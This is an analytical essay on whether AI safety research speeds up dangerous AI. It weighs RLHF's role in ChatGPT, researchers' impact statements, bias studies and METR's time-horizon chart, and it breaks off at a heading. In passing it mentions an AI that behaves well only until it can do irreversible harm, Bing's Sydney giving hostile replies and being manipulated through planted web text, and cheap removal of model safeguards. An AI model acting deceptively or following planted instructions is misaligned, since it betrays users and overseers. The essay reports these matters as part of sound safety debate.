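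Another reason is consent. Many people think it is worse to impose a harm on someone than to fail to provide a benefit of the same size, especially if that person had no say. A researcher who counts such harms double would reject a project that does 10 units of good and 6 of harm, because its value would fall from +4 to −2.

How well this objection applies to AI research depends on who gains and who loses. It is strong if a company earns money from a release and the public bears most of the risk. It is weaker if the people exposed to the harm are also the ones the research would protect, because they agreed neither to faster AI progress nor to going without the safeguard. Someone who thinks only total consequences matter would give consent no separate weight.

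### Harms that rest on better evidence

The remaining reason concerns evidence. Suppose a researcher believes, before looking at a particular project, that the effects of research on AI risk are usually small and are as likely to be bad as good. She represents this belief as a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5, so she expects about two-thirds of effects to lie between −5 and +5. With this sceptical prior, she doubts any claim of a large effect until she sees good evidence for it.

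She then gets two estimates. One is that the project will do 10 units of good, with a standard error of 10. The other is that it will do 10 units of harm through a different route, with a standard error of 5. To combine each estimate with her prior, she multiplies it by

25 ÷ (25 + error²),

where 25 is the square of the prior's standard deviation. The less precise the estimate, the more it shrinks towards zero.

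| Estimate | Standard error | Multiply by | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 10 | 25 ÷ 125 = 0.2 | +2 |
| −10 | 5 | 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5 | −5 |
| +10 | 5 | 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5 | +5 |
| −10 | 10 | 25 ÷ 125 = 0.2 | −2 |

The first two rows show her estimates, which seemed to cancel out, but after the adjustment the project has a value of −3. The benefit would have needed an estimate of +25 to balance the harm. In the last two rows, the harm is the vaguer of the two, and the same project has a value of +3. She applies the same rule to good and bad effects in both cases, so the unequal weights come entirely from the quality of the evidence.

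The result also depends on her prior. If she thought large effects were common and used a standard deviation of 20, the revised estimates would be +8 and −9.4, and the difference in evidence would matter much less. If she kept the standard deviation at 5 but expected each effect to be +3 before seeing any evidence, perhaps because well-meant research usually helps a little, the revised estimates would be +4.4 and −3.5, and the project would look slightly beneficial. DiGiovanni would ask why she chose any of these priors over the others.

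In AI safety, the evidence for harm is often weaker than the evidence for benefit. A team can measure how often its model refuses dangerous requests, but it can only guess how much its method will speed up a competitor. The person in the online exchange who wanted to treat direct and indirect effects alike later suggested that long chains of effects perhaps deserve less weight, because they are more fragile and people are more likely to have missed something that pushes the other way. But the same applies to long chains that lead to benefits. The benefit the team cares about may be a lower chance of catastrophe in ten years, rather than a higher refusal rate. If the team assumes it can estimate that benefit as precisely as it can measure refusals, it will lower its estimate far too little to account for the uncertainty.

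### Experiments on judgement

People can also weigh harms and benefits unequally for no good reason. Psychologists have studied several ways this happens, though most of their studies asked members of the public or students about other subjects.

The philosopher Joshua Knobe's 2003 paper *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* describes a company chairman who starts a programme purely to make money. The chairman knows that the programme will also affect the environment but says he doesn't care. Some people read a version in which the programme harms the environment, and others read one in which it helps. In the first group, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of the second group said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe also asked people how much blame or praise such a person deserved, and on a scale from 0 to 6 the average was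 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise.

Other researchers have since found the same pattern, although its size seems to vary with people's gender and whether they are managers. By analogy, a safety researcher might get a lot of blame if their method happens to help a competitor, but little credit if it happens to make a competitor's product safer. But the experiment was about intention and blame, so it doesn't show that people overestimate how likely or how large a harm is. People may also blame the chairman partly because he ignores a warning, unlike a researcher who worries about side effects.

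Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal or greater harm caused by doing nothing. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the disease but could itself kill some children. If only the number of deaths mattered, people should accept the vaccine as long as it killed fewer than 10 in 10,000. Most set a limit well below 9, and this group accepted about 5 deaths per 10,000 on average.

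Connolly and Reb (2003) disputed this in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions*. They argued that such studies hadn't convincingly shown a general reluctance to vaccinate, or that such a reluctance would be a bias. Even if the bias is real, its effect on AI research depends on what people see as doing nothing. Someone deciding whether to publish a method may see withholding it as doing nothing, and give too little weight to the people it would have protected. A researcher whose colleagues publish everything may instead see publishing as the default.

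The affect heuristic is a tendency to judge the risks and benefits of something by how one feels about it. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, gave people a short text that described only the risks or only the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives, as either high or low. People who read that a technology had high benefits tended to judge its risks as lower, even though the text hadn't mentioned risks. Efendić and colleagues (2022) found the same tendency when they repeated the experiment with more people.

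Of these experiments, this one is the closest to decisions about research, because it was about technologies. It suggests that someone who likes interpretability will tend to see it as useful and harmless, and that someone who distrusts AI companies will tend to see those companies' safety work as useless and dangerous. Such judgements may be especially misleading in safety research, because the insights most useful for safety are often also the most useful for capabilities.

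People also tend to think an event is more likely when someone spells out the ways it could happen. Tversky and Koehler (1994) explained this in *Support Theory*. They asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. On average, one group put the chance of a natural cause at 58%, while students given more specific categories put heart disease at 22%, cancer at 18% and other natural causes at 33%, a total of 73%. Splitting unnatural causes into specific categories raised their total from 32% to 53%.

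A list of routes by which safety research could do harm, like Schmied's, may therefore make harm seem more likely than a single question about it would. A grant application that describes five routes to a benefit could do the same for the benefit. But Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, found that adding unusual examples to an event's description made people judge the event less likely. A critic who illustrates a harm with far-fetched stories might therefore make readers worry less about it.

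The first two findings suggest that people may give too much weight to harms they would cause themselves. The other two could lead people to overweight either harms or benefits, depending on how they feel about the research and which effects they have heard described in detail. So newcomers who read long lists of harms could be too cautious, while established researchers who love their own projects could be too optimistic.

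### What researchers write about their own work

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its possible positive and negative effects on society. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, for example by writing "Not applicable". The average statement was 169 words long. In a separate survey of authors, the vast majority said they had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one.

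Ashurst and colleagues found that the average statement had 4.6 words with meanings similar to "positive" and 3.6 similar to "negative", along with 1.3 similar to "strength" and 0.6 similar to "limitation". This suggests that authors emphasize benefits more, but word counts are a crude measure. An author who says a method could help doctors is describing a benefit without using any word for "positive". The instructions also asked for positive and negative outcomes, so some authors may just have repeated the wording. And authors who think their project does more good than harm should describe more good, so the imbalance is a bias only if they were wrong.

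*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) is a close reading of 300 such statements. Some listed only benefits. Others were almost entirely about benefits, with a short warning at the end, such as that any method of this kind could have military uses. In 9% of the statements, researchers indicated that their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. In another 10%, researchers whose work was also theoretical discussed possible effects on society or allowed that there might be indirect ones.

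Some authors also used a counterfactual argument. One team wrote that its method improved on existing ones without introducing a radical new capability, so it was unlikely to help anyone misuse technology that was already available. That may well be true, but the same reasoning also reduces the benefits the paper can claim, and applying it only to harms makes almost any incremental paper look good.

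Efficiency was the most common topic Nanayakkara and colleagues counted, appearing in 30% of the statements, usually as a benefit. Authors said that faster or cheaper methods would save money, use less energy or let more people train models. But Hendrycks and Mazeika include efficiency among the general capabilities that safety researchers should avoid advancing, so the same effect can count as a benefit on one form and a harm on another. Counting positive and negative words can't show which form is right, because that depends on whether faster AI progress is good.

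The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. Ashurst and colleagues praise its thoroughness and mention its discussions of misuse, fairness and energy use. But the indirect effect people now argue about most is that GPT-3 encouraged other companies to build large language models. Even careful authors may concentrate on how people will use a system and overlook how competitors will respond to it.

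In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the required statement with a checklist, which still asks about negative effects. Papers from 2026 answer it differently. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) reports briefly discussing one benefit, that its statistical method could reduce misleading results, and not addressing negative effects. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) answers that the question doesn't apply. It mentions benefits, such as a less resource-intensive way to understand how a model trains, but no harms, on the grounds that the method is a tool for understanding neural networks. But H3's designers found that kind of research useful for building a new neural network.

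*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) says more than the other two papers. Although it is mostly theoretical, it warns of a specific indirect harm. People might cite its mathematical results as proof that a system reasons reliably, when they should test the system on the task at hand. Three papers can't show how common each kind of answer is, but this one makes it harder to argue that theorists have nothing to say about indirect harms.

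A more recent study, *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), suggests that neither optional nor required ethics statements get most researchers to think hard about harm. The study looked at two music-technology conferences, ISMIR and NIME, and at 25 prominent papers on AI that generates music.

| Papers | Was a statement required? | What authors did |
|---|---|---|
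| 133 papers at ISMIR 2024 | No, but authors could use an extra page | 37 wrote one, and 29 of those discussed ethical implications |
| 50 AI-related papers at NIME 2024 and 2025 | Yes | 49 wrote one, but few went beyond matters such as funding, consent and sources of data |
| 25 prominent papers | It varied | 13 had one, often written to head off criticism |

Copyright infringement was mentioned in 13 of the 29 useful ISMIR statements but in only two of the 13 statements in the prominent papers, although the systems in those papers generate music. Most of the prominent papers had at least one author from industry, and Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of even acknowledging the problem. If so, authors may be most reluctant to discuss the harms that could damage them most. But the two groups of papers also differ in subject and date, so the comparison doesn't prove that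 reluctance explains the gap.

### What researchers say when asked

Statements for a conference may not reflect what researchers think in private. For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American universities, nine of whom worked mainly on AI or related areas. All 20 said researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, and 18 had already seen their own research cause some. Yet none tried to anticipate them as a regular part of their research. Ten said they didn't spend enough time thinking about them, and four said they spent none.

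Several participants thought good intentions made harm less likely. One, whose research was designed to reduce an existing problem, said "it doesn't make sense for me to worry about the negative consequences". Safety researchers could easily reason the same way, since nearly all their work is meant to reduce a problem. Other participants believed that people who wanted to misuse a language model would probably choose someone else's, or that a prototype was at too early a stage to matter. One team expected little interest in a demonstration it released, but the public sent it more than a million inputs designed to expose its flaws.

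Some participants relied on their university's ethics board to catch problems. In the United States, these boards protect people who take part in studies, and the rules governing them exclude wider effects on society from review. Students relied on their supervisors, while some senior academics assumed that students had learned about ethics in class, and none of these groups has clearly agreed to look for indirect harm.

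Participants did respond once a problem became visible. Thirteen said that an unintended consequence had affected their later decisions, for example by leading them to change a project or drop an idea. One changed research topics after reading Reddit comments about a video of the work. These responses give some hope that feedback would help, but they also mean researchers react mostly to harms that someone can see and complain about. If a paper brings powerful AI a day closer, researchers will get no such feedback because nobody will notice.

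Twenty interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, and the participants weren't AI safety researchers, who might think about such effects more. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed about 125 people in that field. Its report, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, says respondents generally disagreed with the claim that nobody should do alignment research that might advance capabilities. They also generally disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. Still, more than 60% supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically.

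AE Studio suggests that these researchers think capabilities are advancing so fast that alignment work is unlikely to add much to that progress. That would match the view that side effects are usually small, but the wording of the claim allows other explanations. Almost any useful research has *some* probability of advancing capabilities, so even a cautious researcher could reject a ban on all such research. Others may expect real side effects but believe the benefits are larger. The survey doesn't show how large a side effect would make them give up a project.

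Respondents also wrongly predicted that the alignment community would see work on capabilities and alignment as incompatible, when most of it didn't. A newcomer with the same false impression might drop a useful project for fear of disapproval. That would support the complaint about paralysis, although the survey didn't ask whether anyone had done this. AE Studio recruited nearly all respondents through posts on two online forums, and most of the alignment researchers were under 30, so senior people at AI companies may have different views.

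### Who gets the credit and who bears the harm

Do and colleagues' interviewees blamed much of the problem on pressure to publish. Universities reward papers, and time spent looking for indirect harm delays the next one. One interviewee, an associate professor, said some AI researchers start a project and have a paper written within three months. Another said reviewers rarely take the impact statement seriously when they decide whether to accept a paper. Ashurst and colleagues add that researchers may have an incentive to write about minor risks, or risks that don't threaten their own or their employer's interests.

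Suppose a paper is worth 10 units to its author's career and does 1,000 units of harm, spread evenly over 8 billion people. Her share of the harm is about a ten-millionth of a unit, so she gains by publishing even though everyone else together loses a hundred times as much. She would also gain about 10 units if the paper did 1,000 units of good, because her share of the benefit would be just as small. Her career therefore gives her a reason to publish in both cases, but no reason to find out whether the paper does harm or good.

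A researcher has a motive to believe that her paper is beneficial, because most people don't like to think they are doing harm. This wishful thinking is more harmful when several teams have similar results, because the most optimistic team can publish even if the others hold back. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse.

Credit is also easier to trace than blame. A paper has its author's name on it, and people who build on it cite it. When research contributes to harm through a competitor's product or an investor's decision, there may be no record of the connection. An engineer at a company, for example, can use an idea from a safety paper without telling anyone.

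Incentives can also favor caution. In a community that worries about AI risk, someone who warns of a new danger may gain respect, and a critic rarely faces consequences when a mistaken warning prevents useful research. The harm from excessive caution is at least as hard to trace as the harm from publishing, because research that was never done leaves no papers to cite.

Even researchers who want to report a harm may find it difficult. Two interviewees discovered unintended consequences only after publishing and wanted to add a note to their papers, but they could do so only by withdrawing the work or adding enough new results for another publication. Do and colleagues suggest that digital libraries let authors attach such lessons later, and that conferences accept reports on projects that researchers changed or cancelled because of an unexpected effect. Authors could then get credit for finding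 harms, including harms in their own work.

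## Did research on human feedback bring advanced AI closer

Christiano helped develop RLHF at OpenAI as part of his safety research. In January 2023, two months after the company released ChatGPT, he defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He thought this put him among the 100 people who had sped up AI the most, but not the top 10. One of his critics thought ChatGPT alone had brought powerful AI closer by two to four months. Much of the disagreement is about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success.

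### How RLHF works and why safety researchers built it

A language model that has only learned to predict internet text may respond to a question with more questions, because web pages often contain lists of them. RLHF trains the model further, towards answers that people like. An interview with Long Ouyang and others, published by the software company Arize, describes the method as one model trying to do a good job according to another. It usually has four steps:

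1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. This gives the training a head start but isn't strictly necessary.
2. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences by giving each answer a score.
4. The first model answers new requests, and the training adjusts it so that its answers get higher scores.

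In the standard version, the reward model puts the chance that someone will prefer answer A to answer B at

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73%. The reward model can score far more answers than people could read, so a limited number of human judgements can guide training on many answers that nobody has rated.

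Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge its actions and train it to take the ones they judged best. He expected this to cause problems eventually, because people can't always tell whether an action is good, and an AI might behave well only until it could do irreversible harm. He wanted to work on more ambitious methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge. But those methods also involve training AI on expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that was impractical.

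Christiano's first project at OpenAI showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could work. Irving then built a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano later took over the team and helped refine the method until it seemed ready for use in products. He left at the start of 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT was released.

He still thinks the work was valuable, because researchers learn more about how a method fails by building it than by arguing about it, and it is hard to interest others in fixing the flaws of a method nobody has tried. Researchers also get practice at turning theory into working systems. But he concedes that most of the follow-up research didn't work well on GPT-3 and only began to work later. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on models about 100 times smaller than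 they turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to build RLHF and spent those years on other work, which he considers the best argument that his work had little impact.

### The charge against it

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen makes the main charge in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), where he writes that "practical alignment work is extremely accelerationist". He compares ChatGPT with Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that users could easily get to do terrible things. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, he thinks, newspapers would still mention AI only briefly on their inside pages. Because it behaved better, customers wanted it, investors saw a profit in it and governments tolerated it. Nielsen admires Christiano's essay but thinks Christiano only partly faces up to how much his work will hasten dangerous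 AI.

A critic commenting on the essay argued that RLHF was more or less the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had raised OpenAI's value and set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. The critic's best guess was that this added about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities.

Christiano disagreed with nearly every step of this argument. OpenAI had also made the underlying model significantly more capable between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on which it built ChatGPT. He thought that companies could get nearly the same results by training models to imitate good answers, and that someone would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially. He also thought safety researchers should worry more about having helped train large language models than about RLHF.

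### From $10 billion to weeks

Christiano first objected that applying the critic's way of assigning credit to every factor would account for far more investment than there was. Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the original GPT-3 also mattered, and he didn't think each could have been responsible for such a large sum.

The critic answered with a rough estimate for 2023. Total investment in AI was perhaps $200–500 billion, including large companies' internal spending. That total might vary by about 50% from year to year, and about half of the variation, or $50–125 billion, might depend on which products succeeded. ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20% of that amount to be responsible for $10 billion, which the critic thought was reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

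Christiano hadn't realised that the critic was defining investment so broadly, and said he would probably be happy to agree to an increase of 2–5%. He also corrected his own objection. When independent causes push investment up or down, their squared effects add up, rather than the effects themselves. A hundred causes that each move investment by $10 billion would together produce a typical variation of only $100 billion, because √(100 × 10²) = 100. Many causes could therefore each have a $10 billion effect.

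He then guessed that 2–5% more investment would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He didn't show his working, but a simple model gives similar answers. The model assumes that 1% more investment speeds up progress by 0.3%, because shortages of chips and skilled people limit what extra money can do. An increase of 2–5% would then bring AGI forward by about two to five days if it lasted one year, or about one to two weeks if it lasted three.

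The critic thought this money would speed up AGI three to five times as much as average, because much of it would go to companies trying to build AGI rather than to ordinary applications. If the effects scale proportionally, Christiano's range of one to two weeks becomes three to ten weeks.

| Estimate | What it covers | How much sooner AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
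| Christiano | 2–5% more investment for one year | Less than a week |
| Christiano | 2–5% more investment | 1–2 weeks |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT, all things considered | 1–4 weeks |
| Christiano's 1–2 weeks with the critic's multiplier | The same investment, aimed more directly at AGI | 3–10 weeks |
| The critic | ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

The critic's total was higher because it included a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and because extra investment in one year may lead to more in later years. If there were a 5% chance that ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by two years, and a 95% chance that it had done so by 3–10 weeks, the average would be about 8–15 weeks. That is close to the critic's answer, but about five of those weeks come from a scenario that nobody has a good way to check.

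Another commenter thought the investment figures were inflated. A single company spending $50 billion a year would be paying for about 55,000 people, assuming $300,000 in salary and $600,000 for equipment per person. That is a large part of the workforce at companies of this kind. The commenter guessed that the major companies were spending about $50 billion between them. However, a smaller total makes ChatGPT's share larger if the extra $10 billion stays fixed. Adding the critic's $100 billion for start-ups gives a total of $150 billion, and $10 billion is nearly 7% of that.

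All these numbers are guesses, and most are about ChatGPT. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would mean RLHF brought advanced AI at least 4–8 weeks closer. Christiano would attribute much less of the impact to RLHF.

### Whether someone else would have built it

Christiano says he never doubted that someone would eventually use RLHF. He thinks John Schulman, whose team he believes built ChatGPT, would have built RLHF or something equally good, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. According to Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman did lead the creation of ChatGPT. Patel also names him as an author of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for RLHF, so he already had the main tool he needed.

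The critic was unimpressed because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would remove a commercial bottleneck. An RLHF team with no ties to Christiano or his colleagues would be better evidence. The critic knew of none that focused on capabilities, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Irving had moved to DeepMind, so RLHF there wouldn't have been independent either.

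The critic also pointed out that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without a rival doing the same. The gap was about two and a half years, counting from the publication of GPT-3, which makes the point slightly stronger. But the delay also fits Christiano's explanation that companies had little reason to use RLHF until their models were good enough to sell.

The critic also accused defenders of RLHF of inconsistency. The critic remembered them claiming that the work mattered for safety because it might not happen without them, but now they were saying that someone else would have done it anyway. Christiano answers that he was only ever trying to make RLHF happen sooner. This is consistent, but it means the harms also came sooner. The harm was limited because hardly any chatbots were worth selling in 2019, but the benefit was limited too, because the models were too small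 for debate to work.

### The chat window or the training

Christiano thought people were excited about ChatGPT mainly because it was a conversational assistant that was easy for anyone to use, and because they hadn't noticed how good language models had become. OpenAI staff partly agree. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Schulman said ChatGPT was not much better than earlier models on standard benchmarks but was "more accessible and usable". His colleague Liam Fedus said the team had started from the same language model as InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI system, and had trained it in a similar way. They mainly added some conversational data, which helped a lot.

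InstructGPT used RLHF but never became a sensation, which is good evidence that RLHF alone wasn't enough to make ChatGPT a success. Because both systems used RLHF, comparing them doesn't show that ChatGPT could have succeeded without it.

Comparing two other OpenAI models comes closer to a test of RLHF's effect. According to commenters under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 shared the GPT-3.5 base model. OpenAI trained the first to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and the second with a reward model and PPO. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. One person who used the models most days found the step from the original GPT-3 to 002 much larger than the step from 002 to 003. Another had found 002 unimpressive in conversation and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it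 came out.

These are personal impressions, and OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models. Both models learned from human ratings, so the comparison mostly shows whether reinforcement learning uses those ratings better than imitation does. It is weak evidence of how a chatbot would have done without any human feedback. Some commenters counted the training of 002 as a form of RLHF.

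Average quality may also be the wrong thing to compare. One commenter argued that a company worried about its reputation cares most about the worst answers, especially when users are trying to provoke bad ones. If one model gives one outrageous answer in 1,000 and another gives one in 10,000, an ordinary test would hardly show the difference. But ChatGPT had about 13 million visitors a day in January 2023. If each asked one question, the first model would give about 13,000 outrageous answers a day and the second about 1,300.

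Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, seemed to provide an example when it became notorious in February 2023 for hostile replies to users. The critic, relying on guesses by the blogger Gwern, believed that Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best alternative to RLHF and had ended up with a product that wasn't commercially viable. Others replied that Microsoft might just have trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, although neither had been trained with RLHF in the narrow sense. Sydney also read web pages, so users could manipulate it by planting text online. The case suggests that bad behaviour can ruin a chatbot, but not that only RLHF could have prevented that behaviour, because nobody in the discussion knew for certain how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

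### Substitutes and spending since 2023

Developers have since found other ways to do parts of what RLHF does. *The Origin and Future of RLHF*, an interview with the researcher Nathan Lambert, covers two of them. In constitutional AI, a model judges answers against a written list of principles, which replaces many of the human judgements. Direct preference optimization (DPO) still uses people's preferences but trains the model on them directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. For mathematics and programming, developers can also use reinforcement learning in which a computer checks the answers, though it can't check politeness in the same way.

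Constitutional AI and DPO support Christiano's claim that companies didn't need RLHF in its original form. But both methods learn from comparisons between answers, and their inventors already knew from RLHF that this worked. The two methods are therefore weak evidence about how soon anyone would have developed similar methods without RLHF.

The growth in AI investment is easier to see than its cause. Orosz (2023), who writes a newsletter about the software industry, called ChatGPT the catalyst for a surge in AI investment and reported that it had passed 100 million weekly users within a year. But some of the investment came before ChatGPT. According to Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT*, OpenAI built its technology with billions from Microsoft. Still, AI spending is now so large that the critic's figure of $10 billion could be much too low if ChatGPT caused even a small part of the boom.

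Christiano suggested asking instead how much investment ChatGPT moved forward, and by how long. He expected people to notice how good language models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If AI progresses 1.5 times as fast during an investment boom, starting the boom 15 weeks early adds what would have been 7.5 weeks of progress at the old speed. At the boom's speed, that progress takes 5 weeks, so ChatGPT would have brought AGI forward by 5 weeks. If the boom would otherwise have started a year later, the figure would be about 17 weeks.

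However, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with RLHF too. The 15-week delay is a reasonable guess for a world without ChatGPT, but without RLHF, companies might have taken longer to build a chatbot they were willing to release. How much longer depends on how good the substitutes for RLHF would have been, which is what Christiano and the critic disagree about most.

### What a few weeks are worth

An earlier estimate assumed that a month of faster AI does ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good. On that assumption, three days of acceleration cancel about a month of safety progress, and RLHF could easily have contributed that much. An acceleration of 4–8 weeks would cancel 40–80 weeks of safety progress, which is much harder to justify, especially since the follow-up research took longer to work than Christiano expected.

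But losing a week matters more at some times than at others. Christiano thinks that bringing forward a surge of attention to AI, like the one ChatGPT caused, by a week does no major harm and might even be good, because so few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018. Suppose the surge comes in year 5 and AGI arrives in year 15. If both come a week earlier, people still have ten years in between to prepare, and they lose only a week from before the surge, when few people were working on the problem. If only AGI comes a week earlier, they lose a week in which thousands of people might have been working on it.

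If 200 people are preparing before the awakening and 5,000 after it, losing a week before it loses 200 weeks of work, while losing a week after it loses 5,000. ChatGPT probably did some of both. It made people pay attention sooner, but the money and competition it brought in may also have shortened the time afterwards.

The awakening may have helped safety in other ways. One commenter expected sudden advances in AI to increase public support for regulation, and thought Microsoft and Google might favour rules that smaller competitors would struggle to afford. The open letter calling for a pause in AI development came out less than four months after ChatGPT. The critic expected regulation to become harder, because governments find it harder to regulate a technology that two such powerful companies depend on. Christiano and the critic both thought the number of people or companies entering the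 field might matter more than the weeks of acceleration, and an estimate in weeks only partly captures the effect of these entrants.

Nielsen sees more value in delay because he is less worried about losing control of AI than about the power it would give to whoever uses it. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that AI companies already have good commercial reasons to pay for alignment, while society invests too little in governance and in defences against dangerous technologies. In his view, alignment research makes AI more profitable and leaves less time to develop that governance and those defences. He also thinks people can easily remove a model's safeguards, and cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to make an existing open model far more helpful for producing pandemic viruses. In 2023 Nielsen was torn about whether people should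 do practical alignment work. By 2025 he believed that many of those doing it at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a catastrophe more likely, though he said he desperately hoped he was wrong.

His argument gives a reason to value extra time even if few alignment researchers would benefit from it, but it depends on governments and other institutions using that time. Most of them were paying little attention to advanced AI before ChatGPT, so it isn't obvious that a longer wait would have left them better prepared.

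### Delay now and a jump later

Withholding a technique may also make later progress more sudden. Christiano argues that without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer. In his view, progress would have been slower at first, but the underlying models would still have improved, and companies would have rushed to catch up once they realised how capable the models were. One commenter thought the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT had needed little computing power. If so, companies could have caught up quickly.

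Spending could jump in the same way. Christiano would much rather have the training of the first transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion. Suppose companies can afford up to $100 billion for a single training run. If they are spending $10 billion when AI becomes dangerous, they can increase their spending only tenfold, whereas from $1 billion they can increase it a hundredfold, and may do so very quickly. He thinks safety researchers will do most of their useful work on systems that are close to being dangerous, so he especially wants to avoid rushing through that period.

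He expects these effects to cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF, and they could even outweigh it. Suppose avoiding RLHF adds ten quiet weeks now, but the later rush removes seven busy ones. AI still arrives three weeks later. But if a busy week is worth twice as much as a quiet one, the result is a net loss equal to four quiet weeks, because 10 − (7 × 2) = −4.

In Patel's interview, Schulman also said he hoped companies would keep releasing slightly better systems and avoid a "big buildup in potential energy". He was talking about companies holding back finished models, and he is not a neutral judge, because he led the team behind one of the most successful releases. But steady releases do let people find problems while the systems are still fairly weak.

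The argument is weaker if the delay also slows whatever would cause the jump. One commenter thought expected demand from AI was now the main reason for investment in graphics chips. Without ChatGPT, chipmakers might have had less money and less reason to improve those chips, and companies would have had less unused computing power for a later rush. The argument also depends on companies rushing when they found out what their models could do. If governments had used the delay to agree on limits, the jump might have been smaller or not happened at all.

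Christiano also dislikes delaying AI by keeping it unhelpful. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. That might reduce the tax people pay, but it would probably make each tax do more damage. Similarly, safety researchers who refused to make AI do what people want might gain a little time but have less practice at it when the systems became dangerous.

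## Does measuring AI progress speed it up?

ChatGPT was both a product and evidence of how good AI had become, so it is hard to tell how much of its effect came from the evidence alone. A chart of AI progress could bring dangerous AI closer only by changing what people believe and what they pay for, since it doesn't give anyone a better model. The most famous such chart comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

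### What the chart measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the chart, which plots each leading model's time horizon against its release date. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times their successful attempts. It then has an AI agent (a model with tools for working through a task in steps) try each task six times, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

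chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one. The horizon is a measure of difficulty. It doesn't tell anyone how long the AI works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

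The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR researcher David Rein said on the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that a four-month doubling time fitted models from 2024 onwards better. By May 2026 the best models had reached the limit of what METR could measure, and its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. This was partly because METR had too little data on long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

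*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

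### The charge

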